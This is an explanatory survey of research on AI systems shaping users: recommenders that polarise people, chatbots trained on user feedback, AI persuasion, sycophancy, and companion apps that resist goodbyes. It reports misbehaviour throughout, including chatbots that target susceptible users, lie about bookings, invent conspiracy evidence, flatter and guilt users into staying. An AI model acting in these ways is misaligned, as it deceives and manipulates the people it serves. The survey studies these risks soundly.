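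In their simulation, a recommender chose 30 times between left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. The researchers assumed, based loosely on research into polarisation, that seeing the opposing side's content made users more loyal to their own side. The recommender was trained with Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run reward of each choice. With left-wing users, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out their politics. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which made them more partisan, and spent the second half collecting their clicks on left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It left centrists alone, because in this simulation it had no way to polarise them.

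A crude alternative policy earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly settled on tampering even though a mostly harmless policy did about as well. A more hopeful reading is that a company in that position would lose little by ruling out tampering. But the crude policy's random recommendations also polarised users a little, so the comparison doesn't show what a system would earn with no tampering at all.

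### What counts as an unwanted change

A company trying to prevent these shifts would have to predict them and decide which ones to penalise. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose doing both before a new ranker goes live. They train a model of how tastes change on logs of what people saw and chose, and use it to simulate the same people under the new ranker. They score the recommendations by the tastes users have at the time, by the tastes they started with, and by the tastes they would have developed with a random feed, which is meant to approximate having no recommender. Adding the second and third scores to the training reward penalises the ranker for showing items that users would value only after their tastes had changed.

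They tested this on simulated users, with these results:

| Ranker | Judged by current tastes | Judged by original tastes | Judged by tastes under a random feed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The far-sighted ranker got the most engagement, but its recommendations were worth about nothing when judged by its users' original preferences. The short-sighted ranker pushed users in the same direction, but less far. The penalty fixed most of this but reduced the far-sighted ranker's engagement by about 30%. The researchers call that loss slight, but a company that sells advertising would probably disagree. They also say that they designed the simulation so that a far-sighted ranker would act on its incentive, and that real settings may not all be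 like that.

Neither comparison is neutral. A user's original tastes are a poor standard if the user has learned something since, and the researchers don't want a system that tries to keep people as they are. A random feed reflects whatever people post, so if most posts are angry, the tastes a user supposedly develops naturally come from reading angry posts.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Carroll, Foote and colleagues, explains why a better baseline may not exist. In one example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a believer in conspiracy theories by showing them to him. Before he converts, Bob gives the first one −100 points and wants never to see another, even if he later becomes a believer. As a believer, he gives each one 100 points and wants to keep seeing them, even if he later stops believing. No policy is best by both sets of standards.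 A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will accept the initial loss and convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

Judging the system by Bob's original wishes would protect him here, but only because he starts out as a sceptic. If he started as a believer, the system could follow the same rule and keep feeding him conspiracy theories indefinitely. The researchers make the same point with a therapy chatbot, which might keep encouraging a patient's unhealthy thoughts because he endorsed them at the beginning. They compare eight ways of defining what the system should aim for, and find that each either allows influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that it would have the system do nothing in many settings.

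The mathematics also cannot identify the bad cases. Bob's numbers could equally describe someone who hates running until a coach gets him started and is then glad he did. It is much easier to object to the conspiracy feed than to the coach, though both change what Bob wants, so the objection must rest on something other than the change itself. The definition of agency suggests looking at how his wishes changed, and in particular whether he had reasons he could examine. Similarly, Krueger and colleagues would rather remove a system's incentive to change people than reward it for keeping them the same, since good arguments and new evidence change people too.

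### Chatbots trained on simulated users

A chatbot that learns from thumbs-up ratings faces a similar incentive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when such a chatbot learns from people who can be led to approve of bad answers. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta that already had safety training. Another language model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round of training, the researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, then adjusted the chatbot accordingly, without ever telling it to manipulate anyone.

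Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings the researchers tried. When users talked about their addictions or violent urges, the chatbot learned to encourage them. When a simulated pharmacist considered selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets, the trained chatbot called the plan clever and told her how to avoid getting caught. In a booking service whose software always failed, the chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions, and to leave out the drawbacks when users asked whether they should try something harmful.

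In the therapy setting, the researchers then made most of the users reward good advice. Even when only 2% rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot learned to pick those users out and encourage them, while giving everyone else proper advice. In that experiment it could read a short profile of each user, and the profiles of susceptible users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It also learned to target susceptible users without such hints. In a version with equal numbers of both kinds of user, whose profiles differed only in favourite colour, it learned to target users with the right colour, and learned this faster. In another version the two groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by their replies. It then gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and in 20% of conversations with the others. Those 20%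 were mistakes as measured by the reward, and they show that targeting doesn't reliably spare other users.

The safeguards worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, though it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking service, it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking. Public tests for flattery and toxic language also failed to detect the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original, which would make sense if it behaves badly only towards the kinds of users the tests don't imitate.

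The researchers also had a trained chatbot write out private reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, and it sometimes openly accepted deceiving people for their own good. This looks like intent, but written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from it.

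All the users were simulated, and they were sometimes implausible. In the advice setting, for example, users who did the harmful thing always had a good experience, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. They argue that the behaviour could emerge even if only a small minority of real users gave feedback of this kind. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how often the behaviour would emerge. They found the same pattern in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small by the standards of 2026. In a separate study that included real people, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues found that training on human ratings can make a chatbot better at convincing raters of wrong answers.

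In most of these results, the chatbot exploited people rather than changing them. The pharmacist already wanted permission, and the chatbot learned to give it. The advice setting is closer to Russell's argument, because the users were undecided and the chatbot pushed them towards an action that would improve their later ratings. The chatbot also gave only one or two replies in each conversation. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and didn't produce noticeably more harm. A chatbot can therefore learn to manipulate people without long-term planning, but the experiment doesn't show it gradually reshaping what someone wants.

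### Whether deployed systems do this

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues proves that, under weak conditions, a system that maximises users' ratings as they give them will have an incentive to influence those users if it looks far enough ahead. The simulations show that ordinary training methods can find and follow such an incentive when researchers build it in. Neither the proof nor the simulations are evidence of how people respond to a real feed, or of what a real company's software has learned.

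Most rankers have traditionally looked one step ahead. X's published formula, for instance, adds up the predicted reactions to one post at a time. But Carroll and colleagues reported in 2022 that training for long-term engagement was a growing trend, with notable work from YouTube and Meta, and Kasirzadeh and Evans write that Facebook had begun to use reinforcement learning. So systems trained in the way Russell's argument requires do exist. This doesn't show that any of them has learned to change people to get more clicks later, and Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence of this kind occurs in practice.

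The evidence from chatbots is also indirect. Williams and colleagues point out that, as of 2024, the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very harmful happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback or engagement. This is a reason to suspect the training. But these platforms offer companionship, so they may also attract more vulnerable people, which would produce the same pattern however the chatbots were trained.

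Companies can also get the effects of long-term planning without building a ranker that plans. They routinely give different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and keep the version that does best. Suppose the news app in the worked example tests two rankers with fixed rules, one showing only balanced items and the other only outrage. On the first item, the balanced version averages 0.30 clicks per user and the outrage version 0.25. After 20 items, the balanced version has averaged 6 clicks per user and the outrage version about 10, because 88% of the people in the outrage group have become partisans. The company keeps the outrage version, and the people who ran the test may think they have simply found a feed that users like better.

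This is the outer loop from Krueger and colleagues' experiments, except that product managers do the selecting. The researchers don't discuss product tests, so the connection is an inference, and how much it matters in practice depends on how fast people's tastes change. A two-week test can't reward a change that takes two years. Companies often adopt retention as a healthier goal than clicks, but a test that measures whether users are still active months later can reward slower changes.

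It would also be harder to detect. A ranker that plans ahead should sometimes show people items they are unlikely to click on, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's did, and an auditor with access to its predictions could look for that pattern. A short-sighted ranker that won a product test doesn't show this pattern, because each item it shows may well be the one with the best chance of a click. But the company could put both test groups on the same feed afterwards and see whether they still behave differently. If people from the winning group kept clicking on more outrage than the others, the test would have selected a ranker that changed its users. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X found a roughly similar lasting difference, since people kept following the activists the algorithm had shown them. However, it didn't test whether that change was why X's ranking had succeeded.

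## How far chatbots can change minds

A chatbot can write a new argument for one person and answer that person's objections, while a feed can only choose among existing items. Researchers measure the effect by randomly assigning people either to talk with a chatbot instructed to persuade them or to do something else. Because the researchers choose the chatbot's goal, the results show what a company or a person could do with a chatbot, not whether an AI has aims of its own.

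### Chatbots against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares leading chatbots with unusually persuasive people, including champion debaters. The researchers registered their plans in advance and ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a stance on British policy on three scales from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. The participant then exchanged text messages with a chatbot or a human persuader, without being told which. The conversation typically lasted about 14 minutes, and afterward the participant rated the stance again.

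People's answers can drift between two surveys even when nobody has argued with them, so the researchers also had a control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' final ratings, adjusted for their initial ratings. An effect of 10 percentage points (pp) means that the average participant ended up 10 points further along the scale than a similar person in the control group, not that 10% of people changed sides.

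The researchers went to some lengths to find and prepare strong opponents. They picked the best lay persuaders through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose which stances everyone would argue for, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 conversations over their careers, and earned £140 an hour. The chatbots still beat every group:

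| Human persuaders | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best laypeople from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their past conversations had shifted the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. In the researchers' direct comparison, the gain in persuasiveness was 1.0 point, small enough to be chance.

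No individual layperson or debater had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average, though the best, a coached debater, came within 4 points of it. Of the participants who began by opposing a stance, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

The fourth experiment measured an action instead of an opinion. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, a canvasser or a control chatbot, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had previously raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The claim that the AI was more than three times as effective refers to these increases, not to the total amounts given. The stakes were low,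 since participants were deciding how much to give from a pound they had just earned.

The conditions in all these contests favored the chatbots. Conversations were in text, the persuader was a stranger, and the humans couldn't paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may do better by voice, face to face, or with someone who already trusts them. The results therefore don't show that a chatbot would be more persuasive than a person's doctor or sister.

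### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. To test whether speed and length explained the AI's advantage, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the chatbots write at roughly the debaters' speed and length. Those chatbots' lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than 2 points either way.

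The slowed chatbots made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across all the groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

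This is good evidence that volume matters, but it doesn't show why. The experiment changed speed and length together and didn't randomly assign the number of claims. More claims might make a stronger case, be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person cares about, or simply give the impression that there are many good reasons for the view.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had already pointed towards information. They tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, using 707 political issues. Because they varied one feature of the chatbots at a time, their results show roughly what each is worth:

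| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted effect (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the chatbot information about the participant | 0.4 |

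The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the difference between them probably comes from post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text. In their own post-training, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each step and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, which matched a much larger commercial model. A group without much money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot and avoid the safeguards on commercial ones.

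Personalisation increased persuasion much less than many people had feared. Some chatbots were given the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and others were also trained on details such as age and party, but the gain never exceeded 1 point. Akbulut and colleagues note that other researchers have found larger effects from messages tailored to a person's psychological profile, and suggest that differences in method may explain some of the conflict. A chatbot can also adapt to what someone says during the conversation, so it may gain little from having personal details beforehand.

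Some prompts based on persuasion research were less effective than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. They included moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Akbulut and colleagues report that in Lin and colleagues' 2025 election experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland, chatbots also persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

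Getting people to act may take a different approach from changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments in which chatbots tried to get 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions under their own names or give money to a cause. The chatbots had sizable effects on what people did. According to the later paper by Hackenburg and colleagues, these experiments also showed that effects on opinions and on actions can be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information are less effective at getting people to act. The chatbot in the Save the Children experiment therefore concentrated on what a donation would achieve.

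### The cost in accuracy

A chatbot told to use more facts also makes more false claims. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o became more persuasive, but 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with all the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

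The false claims don't seem to make the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims look more like a by-product of asking for many claims.

People are bad at noticing inaccurate claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether the participant thought the persuader had lied. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Someone in a quick text conversation can judge whether a claim would support the conclusion if it were true, but usually can't check whether it is true.

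### Removing and planting conspiracy beliefs

If chatbots persuade with evidence, they should be useful for correcting false beliefs. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that a short conversation with a chatbot substantially reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the reduction lasted.

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested the method when there was little evidence to cite. Within days of each shooting, they recruited people who believed conspiracy theories about the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The chatbot reduced belief in the participant's own theory by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat, and by about 6 points compared with a list of known facts. After the Trump shooting, when almost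 nothing was known about the gunman, the chatbot relied less on evidence than it does with older theories, and instead urged more caution and asked more open questions. A chatbot can therefore persuade in ways other than supplying facts.

The evidence that the effect of debunking carries over to new events is mixed. Two months later, participants who had talked to the debunking chatbot about the Trump shooting were less likely to think the truth about a second attempt on his life would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers found no such effect on beliefs about an attack on a church in Michigan, although participants' general belief in conspiracies was about 3 points lower.

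Chatbots can also persuade people of conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot with permission to lie then argued for or against the theory. The ordinary version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 points when arguing against it. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. It fell to 10% after the chatbot rebutted its own false claims in a second conversation.

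A simple instruction to use only accurate arguments greatly reduced the effect of arguing for a theory, to 4.6 points, while arguing against one still had an effect of 11.0 points. In about 15% of the conversations where the chatbot was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and it often ended up arguing the opposite as it laid out the facts. The remaining effect came largely from true statements that gave a false impression, such as suggestive details without their context. Fact-checkers would have trouble catching this because each statement is correct.

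Newer models differed greatly. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points when they were allowed to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and lowered belief by 14 points despite instructions to raise it.

These experiments may exaggerate how easily chatbots could spread conspiracy theories, because the researchers chose participants who were already undecided. This allowed a fair comparison between arguing for a theory and arguing against it, but people who firmly reject a theory are probably harder to convince. The results also don't show how long planted beliefs would last, because the researchers had to correct them straight after the experiment.

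### Whether this is manipulation

The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, introduced in the first section, come closest to separating manipulation from honest persuasion. The researchers counted how often Google's Gemini 3 Pro used eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one of these tactics when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was given only a hidden goal.

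Despite this difference, the two versions were about equally good at changing opinions on public policy, and both did better than slanted information cards. Participants were less likely to be persuaded when the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it vilified other people or made participants doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the chatbot may have appealed to guilt when it was already failing to persuade.

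The tactics did help in some cases. The chatbot with manipulative instructions was better at strengthening opinions people already held about how to invest, and at getting people to switch sides on health. Results also differed between India and the two Western countries, so a chatbot that seems harmless in a British test about politics could still be manipulative elsewhere. But on the whole, emotional tactics added little in short conversations with strangers. That finding doesn't cover companion chatbots, whose users may feel attached to them.

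A chatbot can avoid all eight tactics and still mislead people. The list doesn't include inventing statistics or choosing true facts that give a false impression, and the conspiracy experiments suggest that both work well.

These experiments most plausibly show that participants mostly did use their judgement, but on evidence they couldn't check. Making the chatbots tell the truth mainly weakened their arguments for conspiracy theories. If the chatbots had bypassed judgement altogether, it should have weakened arguments for and against the theories about equally. Changing someone's mind with true and fairly chosen facts is rational persuasion, and the person loses no agency. But a chatbot that makes facts up because someone has told it to win is deceiving the listener, even if the listener reasons well from what they hear.

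The chatbot that picked its replies by predicted effect is harder to classify. Under the account that defines manipulation as indifference to good reasons, it looks manipulative even when everything it writes is true, because its replies were scored only on how much they would change opinions. Someone who doubts that software can be indifferent could say the same of whoever chose the score.

Chatbots can also mislead people by hiding that they are AI, whatever arguments they make. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue with them. The accounts posed as real people, and some invented personal experiences, including one that claimed to be a rape survivor. After moderators made the experiment public, users protested and the researchers agreed not to publish their results.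 The episode is therefore weak evidence of how persuasive the comments were, though it is a clear example of deception outside the laboratory.

Hiding that the speaker is an AI may not make it more convincing. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that a chatbot was no more persuasive when it claimed to be human. A made-up life story does more than hide that the speaker is an AI, because the reader may take the supposed experience as evidence.

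### From the experiment to the public

Most of the effect fades within months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be zero. The researchers also gave participants a new £1 bonus and found no lasting effect on donations to Save the Children. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

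Still, an average shift of nearly 2 points after one conversation of about 14 minutes is remarkable, and it is hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear. A shift that large across an electorate could matter in a close vote. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect, but these experiments don't test that. The follow-up wasn't in the original registered plan, so its results deserve a little more caution than the main ones.

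A bigger obstacle is getting people to have the conversation at all. The participants in these studies were paid volunteers. In the 2025 experiments they could leave after two exchanges without losing any money, but they stayed for seven on average, so many evidently found the discussion interesting. However, they had already signed up for a study, unlike most people scrolling through their phones.

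In survey experiments by Chen and colleagues, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos made to win people over, including real campaign advertisements. Both a chatbot and a three-minute video increased the share of people who supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points. The increase fell to about 5 points after five weeks. The researchers then advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people a dollar to talk to it. The advertisement reached 8,253 people and produced 73 conversations in which the user wrote at least two messages, fewer than one for every hundred people who saw it.

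From figures like these, Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. But they assume that a video is only 1% as effective in real life as in the experiment, while a chatbot is just as effective. The 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. With the median estimate of 14%, videos would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Chatbots may well be cheaper one day, but these numbers don't show that they already were in 2025.

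The best reply to these objections is that many people already talk to chatbots without being drawn in by an advertisement. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, according to Bengio and colleagues, and some of them ask about politics. A company that wanted to influence them could change how its chatbot answers, without having to find an audience. Users might not notice, and they would be asking for information rather than expecting an argument. The experiments with paid volunteers may therefore be a better guide to what a chatbot's owner could do than to what an ordinary campaign could do, though they don't show that any owner is doing it.

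Persuaders outside the laboratory also have rivals. A voter who hears from one side's chatbot may hear from the other side's the next day, along with friends, newspapers and their own party. None of these experiments had two persuaders with opposite goals compete to convince the same person. The closest test was the correction in the conspiracy experiments, which left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. But that correction came immediately, from a chatbot that admitted it had misled them, which few propagandists would do.

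The conspiracy experiments also give some reason to think that false claims would do worse in public than in private. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. Chatbots that argued against the theories reduced the share of people willing to post in favour of them by 24 percentage points. Chatbots that argued for the theories increased it by at most 9 points, even when they had changed people's beliefs just as much. People may be more careful about what they put their name to than about what they privately believe. However, the posts were never published, so the experiments measured only people's intentions.

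Competition between chatbots would not necessarily leave the public in charge. If rival campaigns rely on the same few models, the companies that make those models can decide which side gets more persuasive help. GPT-5.2's refusals show that a model can already decline to argue for one side while arguing effectively for the other. Few people will object when a model refuses to argue for conspiracy theories, but a company could also make it refuse to argue for one side of a tax debate or an election.

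## Flattery, attachment and dependence on chatbots

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or praise users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the chatbots which side to argue, but a sycophantic chatbot supports whatever the user already favors. For example, it tells one user that quitting her job is brave, and tells another, who has decided to keep his, that staying is wise. Ordinary training on people's ratings of chatbot answers can produce this tendency.

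### How approval becomes flattery

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw. One possible answer points out the flaw and another praises the plan. Some raters miss the flaw and others find the kinder answer more pleasant, so the praise wins 55% of comparisons. A reward model trained on these choices scores the praise 0.2 points higher, by the formula in the first section.

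Training the chatbot on these scores makes praise more common. If β is the weight of the penalty for straying from the original model, the ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(score/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 0.1, a lead of 0.2 points multiplies the odds of praise by e², or about 7.4. A chatbot that praised such plans half the time before training would then praise them 88% of the time, or 98% with β = 0.05. These numbers are invented, and real training only approximates the ideal solution, but they show how a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the chatbot.

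Sharma and colleagues found that raters preferred sycophantic answers to correct ones at significant rates, according to *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026). *Via Negativa* concludes that no amount of data about what people prefer can solve this problem. That seems too strong, since developers can also reward accuracy or change the training method. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, proposes training that stops a chatbot from agreeing with users more than it did beforehand, while otherwise changing the result as little as possible. This would not remove any flattery already present in the original model.

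### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for answers that are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

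OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reaction, as companies do in the product tests discussed earlier, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy in future and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users seem to like the model.

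OpenAI's explanation is plausible but unproven. The company called it an early assessment, and didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs-up data to see whether the flattery went away. But Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated users, described earlier, show that training on such ratings can produce similar behaviour. OpenAI's admission that it released the update despite its testers' doubts is easier to believe, because it makes the company look bad.

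### Flattering advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common flattery is by checking how often 11 models approved of things users had done or planned to do. In response to general requests for advice, the models approved 48% more often than human advisers did. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

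The Decoder gives the example of someone who hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The top human answer explained that visitors to a park without bins should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

The 51% figure shows that the models often disagreed with the forum, but not that flattery was the reason. The models had to give a bare verdict for or against the post's author, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper with the same title, so a model that guessed at random would side with the author about half the time. The comparison with human advisers is better evidence, although it counts only answers that clearly approved or disapproved, which were less than a third of all answers for the typical model. The researchers report that other ways of counting gave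 the same pattern.

They then tested the effect on people. In one experiment, 800 Americans each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified. People who talked to the approving version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

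In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined being in a dispute in which the forum had judged them wrong, and then read one answer. An approving answer raised their belief that they were right by 1.5 to 2 points. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read an approving answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Telling people that the answer came from an AI instead of a human lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its effect.

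The main weakness is that no group talked to a neutral chatbot, so the differences could come as much from one version's scolding as from the other's flattery. Unsurprisingly, people preferred the version that took their side. The researchers acknowledge the gap, and say that people often took neutral answers as approval. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined disputes avoid this problem, but the participants had nothing at stake in them.

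Despite these limits, the experiments show that a chatbot's verdict on a personal quarrel can change how people see the quarrel. Participants described the approving chatbot as objective about as often as the disapproving one. People who mistake flattery for an impartial opinion have no reason to discount it, which is why this matters for agency.

### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

Companion chatbots, which people use as friends, partners or confidants, can pressure users more directly. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, then said it was leaving. The researchers repeated this 200 times for each app.

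In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional tactics to keep the user from leaving, such as guilt or a hint of something the user would miss. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support mental health, never used these tactics. This shows that a companion app can work as a product without them.

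The audit measured the content of the apps' messages but did not test whether anyone had designed the apps to respond that way. Several of the apps offer characters created by users, so a character may be clingy because its creator wrote it that way. The apps also have limited opportunity to respond to goodbyes, because only 12% to 23% of conversations in the three real-world sets the researchers examined contained one, though the share was higher in long conversations.

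De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on people by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered the goodbye with one of six replies, and people could leave or keep talking. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
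|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The promise of one more thing made people curious enough to stay, and the other replies made some of them angry enough to answer back. Many stayed out of politeness, and one participant reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". Greater enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The promise of one more thing kept people longest, and it made them no more likely to want to quit the app than an ordinary goodbye did. Customers may therefore push companies to drop the crudest tactics but not the most effective one.

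These hooks are a weak way to keep people captive. Even the most effective one held them for about a minute and a half, and three quarters of those who kept typing said again that they were leaving. The hooks are still a fairly clear case of manipulation, because they exploit people's manners or curiosity to delay them after they have decided to go.

Users have complained of chatbots that resist more strongly when they try to leave. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) collects public reports of companion chatbots that begged users not to delete them, and of role-playing systems that wrote the user's own character as staying after the user had chosen to leave. Yang selected these reports because they described such behaviour, so they don't show how common it is.

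### Attachment over four weeks

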